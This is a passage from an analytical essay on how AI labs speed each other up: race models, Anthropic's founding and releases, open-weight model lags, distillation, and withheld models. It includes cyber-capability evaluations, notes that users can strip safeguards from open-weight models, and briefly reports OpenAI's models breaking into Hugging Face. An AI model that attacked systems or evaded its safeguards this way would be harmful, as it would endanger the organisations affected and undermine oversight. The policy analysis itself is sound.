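| They leave frontier work and nobody takes their place | 12% | +1 point |
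| They stay at A and make it more careful | 11% | +2 points |
| They stay at A and only make it more capable | 13% | none |
| A careless new lab gets the staff and money | 14% | −1 point |

Staying at OpenAI takes up two rows because the founders might have restrained the company from inside, or they might have lost the arguments while helping it build better models. They left after a dispute, which suggests their influence was limited, though not that they had none.

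Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether C should exist, if they give the rows different probabilities. Someone who thinks all four rows are equally likely would conclude that founding C raised the risk by 0.5 points. Someone who gives the last row a 70% chance and the others 10% each would conclude that it lowered the risk by 0.4 points.

The right baseline also depends on when the decision is made. In 2021 few companies were trying to build models like these, so without Anthropic, it might have been some time before another company took its place. If Anthropic closed today, several large rivals would compete for its customers, staff and data centres. Its managers could therefore be right that closing would change little, even if starting the company changed a great deal. Some of those rivals may be in the race partly because of Anthropic.

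### How one lab speeds up others

Anthropic lists several ways it may help other developers build powerful models sooner. They can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic's terms of service forbid. Anthropic's secrets can leak, and competitors can study its models and infer how to improve their own. It can also attract investment to the whole industry by showing that AI makes money, and its demand for computing power can lead suppliers to expand capacity.

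Outsiders need surprisingly little information to infer how to reproduce a lab's advance. When OpenAI offered a language model that could fill a gap in the middle of a text, outsiders soon guessed that one could be trained by moving the middle of each training document to the end, so that the model learns to write it last. Researchers can also conclude that a problem is worth their time just from knowing that a rival has made something work.

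Distillation, leaks and inference mainly help labs that are behind, because a rival that already knows the method gains nothing from them. Investment and extra computing power can speed up the leaders as well, but a lab's contribution there also depends on what earlier labs had already done. ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted chatbots before Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023. Anthropic may later have shown that businesses will pay a great deal for AI. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

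Faster progress could make AI more or less dangerous, and Anthropic gives reasons for both. Acceleration leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to improve safeguards, and for the rest of the world to adapt or pass laws. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Advanced AI might arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks mostly avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. It might also arrive before computer hardware is extremely plentiful. Having that much hardware could make progress even faster and concentrate more power in the hands of whoever controlled the AI.

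Two of the reassuring arguments are hard to reconcile with some of the channels listed. Distillation and leaks can help developers in authoritarian states catch up, which would shrink the democracies' lead. Reserving computing power encourages suppliers to make more hardware, but Anthropic hopes advanced AI will arrive before hardware becomes more plentiful. So the effect of acceleration on risk depends partly on how the acceleration happens.

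Anthropic rates the direct risks from its models as low or very low in every category it examined. It concludes that its work so far passes a cost-benefit test for society, and treats acceleration as a caveat that is difficult to analyse. But the smaller the direct risks are, the more the result depends on acceleration. A lab whose own models were perfectly safe could still do great harm by leading a careless rival to build a dangerous model sooner, so the test is incomplete without some estimate of that effect.

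### A race between equal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure that competitors put on each other. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

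Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have been safe with probability s. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. It stops cutting when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

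s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case weak teams cut the most, because strong ones will probably win without taking risks. In the second, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

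| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger, and the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability. More teams reduce the danger in one case. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (for example, μ = 5) and teams with an enmity of 0.5 know only their own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

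Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Anthropic's founders instead split one by leaving OpenAI, and a split that follows a quarrel may also add enmity. But every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race has the same values, so the model doesn't account for the founders' reason for leaving, which was to be more careful than OpenAI.

We can still use the model to test that reason roughly. Take two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 and no information, and suppose that one commits to complete safety. The other then does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82, since it no longer has to cut corners to keep up. The risk is 12%, compared with 50% when both race. But a team with no competitor would choose complete safety, for a risk of zero. So even a perfectly careful entrant raises the risk from 0% to 12% if no one else would have entered in its place,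 and lowers it from 50% to 12% if an ordinary competitor would have.

### Newer models of the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but takes into account only part of the danger that its speed adds. A head start also improves its chance of winning the market. With N labs, each will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard (roughly, the danger added up over time) by at least

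Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start counts, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. For three labs in Gan's example, the threshold is 8.3% a month. If the same labs had to agree on one speed for everybody, it would be only 0.25%, because nobody could get ahead by hurrying.

| Labs racing | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
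|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than estimate the real risk. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan also assumed for the table that extra labs add no danger if the pace stays the same, so the whole increase comes from stronger incentives to hurry. If each new lab instead brings its own danger, labs may race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

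If Anthropic were the third lab in the table, its entry would have raised the risk by 22 points if the place would otherwise have stayed empty, and not at all if an identical lab would have taken it. The model doesn't determine which comparison is right.

Each lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which the industry's total resources are fixed and dividing them among more labs shifts resources towards speed. This suggests that founding a lab could add to the danger even if existing labs would otherwise have absorbed all of its staff and money. The argument that another lab would have taken the staff and money is therefore stronger if that lab would also have been new.

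Labs seem to feel this pressure. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself.

Fear of catastrophe may not restrain the labs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hurt a lab equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when the lab compares leading with following. The prospect of a worse catastrophe then does nothing to discourage racing. In Gan's model the harm doesn't cancel completely, because a lab that slows down also lowers the total danger. The 2025 paper also describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a competitor who expects its own AI to be safer has an additional reason to get there first. If several labs believe this about themselves, their concern for safety speeds up the race.

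Labs do sometimes slow down in these models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances in the background. The danger begins when the more advanced firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle. Two equally advanced firms both pause if they are slightly past that point, but race if they are far past it. This tendency to race persists even when safety research advances almost as quickly as capability can. Starting a new lab could therefore do more harm if it pushes the industry past the range in which firms would choose to pause.

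According to Gan's summary of a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information, probably because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that meet repeatedly need to see each other's progress to know whether a rival has broken an informal agreement.

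Experiments with people support part of the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They also tended to keep choosing it after a round in which both players had chosen it. In a comparable game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe move raises the chance that the company will lose everything it has earned.

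Like bankruptcy, that penalty falls only on the company that took the risk, so the games are a better test of recklessness than of indifference to a shared catastrophe. Still, they suggest that a new lab can do harm by overtaking another lab. Most of the theoretical models assume that competitors are identical, so they leave out both this effect and any benefit from a careful entrant.

### The argument over Claude 3

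In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat the best public models on several tests. Some people concerned about AI safety thought this would push OpenAI to move faster.

The more careful critics explained how that might do harm. Suppose OpenAI brought its next model forward by three months. It could hardly cut training, because the model had to beat Claude 3, but it could cut safety testing. Even if that model was harmless, shorter tests could become normal before a dangerous one arrived. If OpenAI felt less far ahead, it might also give future staff and chips to capability research instead of safety. The general worry is widely shared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

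Defenders of Claude 3's release replied that OpenAI already had reasons to hurry. Claude 3 came a year after GPT-4 and wasn't far ahead of it, and Google had already published strong results for Gemini Ultra. One defender guessed that Claude 3 might bring progress forward by three months at worst. Defenders also thought that a successful Anthropic would spend more on safety and encourage its rivals to do the same.

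OpenAI's later behaviour could not show whether Claude 3 had sped it up. OpenAI might have planned a quick release of its next model all along, and even a late release might have come later without Claude 3. Test scores and release dates show the order of events, but the critics' claim is about what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had waited. OpenAI's internal schedules from before and after Claude 3's release would be better evidence, especially if they showed a change in the time set aside for testing.

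The evidence that Anthropic reacted to OpenAI is more direct. Sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) said that in September 2026 Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had just called for the whole industry to slow down. The report gives a motive, which the public record of Claude 3 doesn't, but it doesn't show how much later the model would have come out if OpenAI had launched nothing.

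### $895 billion in commitments

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Critics could cite this as acceleration on an enormous scale. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be cancelled, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

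Some of the money will pay to replace computing power that Anthropic already uses. The company told investors that capacity costs significantly more under short-term contracts than under multi-year deals, and that it wants to switch to multi-year deals. Moving existing work to a new data centre adds nothing to the industry's total unless somebody else takes over the old chips.

For the rest, the supply-and-demand formula from earlier works in reverse. When a buyer reserves chips, the price rises. Manufacturers then make more, and other buyers make do with less. If s is the elasticity of supply and d is the elasticity of the other buyers' demand,

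share of the reserved chips that are additional = s / (d + s)

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.4, 60 of every 100 chips are additional and 40 would have gone to somebody else. (As before, the formula is for a small buyer, and Anthropic isn't one, so this is only a rough guide.)

While factories are at full capacity, s is close to zero and Anthropic mostly takes chips from others, which may slow its rivals. Once manufacturers have built new factories, s is larger and the same contracts can enlarge the whole industry. A long contract could therefore slow the race in its first years and speed it up later.

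The $895 billion measures Anthropic's size and could be the basis for an attributional share. A consequential estimate depends on what the suppliers would have built without the contracts. Anthropic's effect is small if OpenAI or Google would have signed for the same data centres, but it could be very large if lenders agreed to finance them only because Anthropic had promised to pay for decades.

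### Would others have built large models anyway?

According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic is losing allies in the movement that helped create it. The harshest critics in that movement think the harm began before the company existed.

Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued that OpenAI should make its models larger as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so it would have time to make them safe before anyone caught up. For GPT-3, he wanted to use ten thousand advanced chips at a time when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

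The critics' best evidence is how slowly other companies followed. Researchers at Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook couldn't persuade their managers either. Large Chinese companies treated such models as one project among many. Karen Hao, whose book on OpenAI is the source for much of this history, concludes that no other company was ready to spend so heavily on scale before ChatGPT. On this view, the "someone else will" argument that OpenAI's researchers relied on became true only through their own success.

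The critics also argue that the safety work does not make up for the lost years. Any company selling a chatbot would have had to train it to behave acceptably, because customers and regulators would have insisted. If Amodei and his colleagues had refused to build larger models and campaigned against them, the world might have had several more years to prepare. They gave up that chance again by starting a second company that competed on capability.

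This is a strong case against assuming complete replacement between 2019 and 2022. It doesn't prove that the delay would have lasted for years. GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into large language models well before ChatGPT, and a researcher there had circulated a memo in favour of scale even earlier. (He had come from OpenAI, so the critics could count that as OpenAI's doing too.)

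It is also mostly a case against building GPT-3. GPT-3 was already public when the founders left OpenAI, and starting Anthropic could not change that, so every baseline for the founding should include it. An attributional account of the founders' careers would include both episodes, but a consequential estimate has to treat them as two decisions. The earlier episode does show that the founders had once been too confident that somebody else was about to do the same thing, which is a reason to check their later predictions.

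Defenders answer that other companies would have been at the frontier even without Anthropic. In 2021 OpenAI had the leading language model and Microsoft's money. If Anthropic's founders had stayed there, they would have made OpenAI stronger, and if they had moved to academia, they would have left the most capable models to people whose judgement they had come to distrust. ChatGPT, released while Anthropic was holding Claude back, spurred Google and Chinese investors to act. The companies that later invested in Anthropic wanted a part in the boom and would probably have invested elsewhere to get it.

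The defence is convincing about the money but less so about the people. In 2021 very few researchers had experience of training a model like GPT-3, and several of them went to Anthropic. An investor turned away could have funded another team within months, but that team would have needed time to learn what Anthropic's founders already knew. The founders therefore probably sped up the race compared with a world in which they left frontier work. The direction is less clear if the alternative was staying at OpenAI, which would have had more talent but one fewer rival to worry about.

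## Publishing methods and releasing models

Defenders of Anthropic's founding said that other companies would soon have reached the frontier anyway. Labs can make the same argument when they publish a research method or release a model, and in these cases there is some evidence about how soon others would have done the same. Disclosure usually gives people an ability earlier than they would otherwise have had it, so its effect depends on how much earlier and on what happens in the meantime.

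### How much sooner

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that makes models much better at breaking into computers. If the lab keeps the method secret, there is an 80% chance that somebody else will publish an equivalent in 6 months and a 20% chance that this takes 24 months. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Publishing now brings the method forward by an average of

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 24 = 9.6 months

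Half of this comes from the unlikely case, so a lab that considered only the likeliest date would underestimate the acceleration, putting it at 6 months. The relevant date is when the method would otherwise have reached the people who misuse it, so a rival's discovery in month 6 doesn't count if the rival keeps it secret.

Suppose also that people who misuse the method cause 10 serious incidents a month, or 1,200 over ten years. One attributional rule would assign all 1,200 to the lab that published first, whether others would have found the method in a week or in nine years. A consequential estimate counts only the 96 incidents from the extra 9.6 months.

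Even 96 is too high if defenders eventually learn to block the attacks:

| When the incidents stop | If the lab publishes now | If it keeps the secret (average) | Added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within ten years | 1,200 | 1,104 | 96 |
| In 12 months, because defenders are already at work | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| 12 months after the method becomes public | 120 | 120 | 0 |

In the last row, defenders start work only once they see the attacks, so publishing makes the incidents happen sooner but doesn't add any. In the middle row, secrecy helps because defenders use the extra time to prepare. A lab that keeps a dangerous method secret therefore achieves much more if it also warns the people who would have to defend against it.

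### GPT-2 and the marginal risk of open models

OpenAI made an early attempt to buy time in this way in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model. GPT-2 could write a page of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper and a small version, then released larger versions in stages. A student in Germany who had tried to replicate the full model decided in June not to release his copy. In August two graduates of Brown University released their copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

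Holding back GPT-2 delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months. It probably prevented little harm, since misuse was hard to find even after the release.

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more systematic test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The analyst picks a threat, such as phishing emails, and works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then assesses the evidence on how much risk open models add, which Kapoor and colleagues called their "marginal risk", and how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. They reviewed published studies of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too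 little research to say how much open models added.

This is a consequential estimate whose baseline is existing technology, including web search and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It was a useful correction to studies that counted any dangerous fact a chatbot could recite as a new danger. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

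For cyberattacks, much of the missing evidence now exists. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test open-weight models soon after release. One of their tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

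Safeguards did little to stop such use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused most requests that were openly malicious but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

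### How far open models trail

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and recalculated the index many times from resampled results because the scores are uncertain. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

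The average lag was four months by this generous test, and six months if the open model had to score higher. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because it has only a few such simulations.

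| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 by the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of two open models | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The true gap in general ability may be larger. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Similarly, Z.ai rated its model GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6 at coding, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's private software tests. These comparisons also leave out models that closed labs never release.

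Measuring the lag in months leaves out price. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who wants to attack thousands of small companies might prefer the cheapest model even if it fails more often.

These lags measure how quickly open developers follow frontier labs that publish papers, sell access and lose staff to rivals, as they do now. They don't measure how much the frontier labs speed up open developers. Suppose open developers would need ten months to catch up if the frontier labs disclosed nothing, and actually need four. Disclosure by all the frontier labs together then brings open models forward by six months. Nobody has measured how long catching up would take without disclosure. Any one lab's effect is probably smaller than the combined effect, since followers who learn nothing from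 that lab can still learn from the others.

The lag is a better guide for a closed lab considering publishing the weights of its best model. If somebody else will release a comparable open model in four to seven months, publishing would give the public one roughly that much sooner. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jumps of April 2026, so this estimate could be too low for a model that is far ahead.

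The leading open developer should instead be compared with the next open developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, when it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking. Kimi K3 beat it on the exploit test a month later, by 32% to 24%, and its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. If it did so on time, Z.ai's release gave the public that level of hacking ability about six weeks sooner. An attributional account would assign Z.ai every attack anyone ever carries out with GLM-5.2.

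### What others learn from a release

A lab can reveal a lot without publishing its method or its weights. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same kind of reasoning. Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that researchers had long suspected that letting models think for longer would help, and that o1 showed the idea worked at scale.

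The four months between o1 and R1 don't measure how much o1 sped up DeepSeek. If DeepSeek was already working on reasoning before September, R1 might have come out only slightly later without o1. If it turned to reasoning because of o1, the acceleration could be a year or more. The quick reproduction does show that keeping a method secret gives little protection once rivals know it works and have the skills to look for it.

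Arbel and Tokson note that some technologies are much harder to copy. Companies and governments have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, heavy investment and manufacturing know-how that can't be learned from a paper. AI is somewhat similar where progress depends on having more chips than anyone else. A disclosed algorithm probably spreads faster than an ability that comes from a larger data centre.

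Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives followers more than the knowledge that something works. It takes less compute than discovering good answers by trial and error and doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Labs also distil their own models to make smaller ones, and DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on top of Meta's open Llama models.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic alleged more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They also report that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT and repeats GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence of distillation, because V3 could have learned both from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

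The 16 million exchanges show that the followers thought Claude's answers were worth having, but not how much later their models would have come out without those answers. A consequential estimate would also depend on whether the three companies could have distilled a different lab's model instead.

Distillation passes on only what the stronger model will answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. In 41 test cases, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best models achieved it in 20 cases on average. A plausible explanation is that closed models usually refuse such requests, so there are few answers to learn from. If so, refusals protect against distillation as well as direct misuse.

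### Two models that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. It gave access only to selected organisations, which can use the model to strengthen their own security under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen explain the concern behind such controls: a model that can find and exploit software flaws helps defenders but may also make attacks easier.

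OpenAI released a close rival, GPT-5.5, 16 days later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% at building exploits to GPT-5.5's 41%, but 66% on a set of security puzzles to GPT-5.5's 71%.

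GPT-5.5 came sixteen days after Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have copied it, which is good evidence that OpenAI would have reached similar hacking ability anyway. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the public would have had most of its hacking ability about two weeks earlier than they did. Its lead in building exploits would have lasted longer than that. By late July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

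These comparisons overstate how completely GPT-5.5 replaced Mythos Preview as a danger. CAISI turned off the companies' outer safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, but OpenAI kept its safeguards on in the public version of GPT-5.5, so a criminal using it had less help than the scores suggest. How much restricting Mythos Preview achieved therefore depends on how well its safeguards would have worked in a public release, compared with OpenAI's.

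In August Anthropic disclosed another model, Model 2, and said it had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the successor to Mythos Preview. Crónica Viva's *Anthropic usa a nivel interno un modelo desconocido superior a Mythos 5* (2026) says that Anthropic kept Model 2 internal because it was slightly more capable. But Anthropic's own statement, in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, gives no safety reason. It says Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that the company trains and doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz guesses that Model 2 may be too specialised for customers, or that Anthropic may worry about misuse or about speeding up its rivals.

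Outsiders can't test Model 2, so it is hard to say when rivals matched it. On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The lead looks larger on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers and stops rivals from distilling it. But Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so it may help the company build its next model sooner. Withholding Model 2 could slow Anthropic's followers while Anthropic speeds up. An estimate that counted only the effect on followers would make the decision look more cautious than it may have been.

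### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding a method or model works only until another lab with the same capability releases an equivalent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Suppose five labs can each release a certain kind of model, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each lab examines the evidence honestly, with an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all five withhold the model is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten labs, the chance of a release rises to 65%.

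Nobody in this example is reckless, but the outcome depends on whichever lab is most optimistic, and the more labs there are, the more optimistic that lab is likely to be. GPT-2 is a mild example, because one person who tried to copy it chose not to release the result, and two others released their version two months later.

The curse also limits the excuse that somebody else would release the model anyway. For any one of the five labs, the chance that at least one of the other four releases the model is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so its own decision to release raises the chance from 34% to 100%. The lab would have to know more about its rivals than how many there are to call the release inevitable.

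The 41% assumes that the labs make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be 10%. Real labs probably fall in between, since they read the same research but run many of their own tests.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think. If the five labs released only when a majority judged it safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall to 0.9%. Giving every lab a veto would lower it to 0.001%, but if each lab had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe release dangerous, 41% of safe releases would be blocked.

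Even without a vote, a lab can learn from the others' restraint. Suppose a lab initially thinks a release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If its tests, which are right 90% of the time, indicate that the release is safe, the lab should be 90% confident that it is. If it then learns that two rivals with equally good tests both reached the opposite conclusion, its confidence should fall to 10%.

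This works only if labs explain why they hold back. Anthropic does not mention danger in its statement about Model 2, so a rival with a similar model can infer little from it. The restriction on Mythos Preview was more informative.

Z.ai partly followed the American labs. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected partners got access first. One observer told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement.

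The delay was short, and much of what it protected was already public. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2's weights since June. An estimate of what GLM-5.2's release changed should therefore include the models that others can build from it.

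*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary controls with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at security exploits. That difference matters more than the length of the delay. If a lab that sells access finds after a month that it has misjudged a model, it can withdraw the model and limit the mistake to that month. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the mistake lasts until somebody else would have released an equivalent.

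### Defenders and outside researchers

Disclosure that gives others earlier access also helps people who find and fix security flaws, a benefit not considered so far. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American frontier models had blocked them from helping. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports these benefits, as well as an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

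A lab that counts only 9.6 months of harm should also count only 9.6 months of benefits, so the judgment depends on who makes better use of the extra months.

The Next Web describes a disagreement between Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and a critic, Papadatos. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses.

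Evidence from web browsers supports Papadatos. Browser makers sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, and attackers can find the flaw by reading the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In these cases the defender has already done the hard work of fixing the flaw, but attackers can still exploit it because users don't have the update. Faster updates would help, but many hospitals and small firms install them late.

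Restricted access is meant to give defenders, but not attackers, extra months with a model. There are signs that this worked for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after the model appeared, although the public couldn't use it. Other models were improving at the same time, so Mythos Preview may not have caused the whole spike. Restricted access also helps only the defenders who receive it, and in an emergency these may not include a company like Hugging Face.

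Restricting access first seems the better policy for models with frontier hacking ability, provided that the scheme admits more than a few large companies and that somebody fixes the flaws they find. An 11-day delay like Z.ai's is probably too short to find and fix those flaws.

The case for openness is stronger for outside research. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, requires a model's weights and can't be done through a company's service. Open models also let researchers repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model it serves. But much of this research doesn't need the best model. If open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, withholding frontier weights means that outside researchers study systems a few months old. When abilities jump, as they did in April, those researchers may miss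 problems that appear only in the newest models. A lab could reduce this risk by letting vetted researchers work with the weights on its own computers.

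## Credit for safety research and influence on other labs

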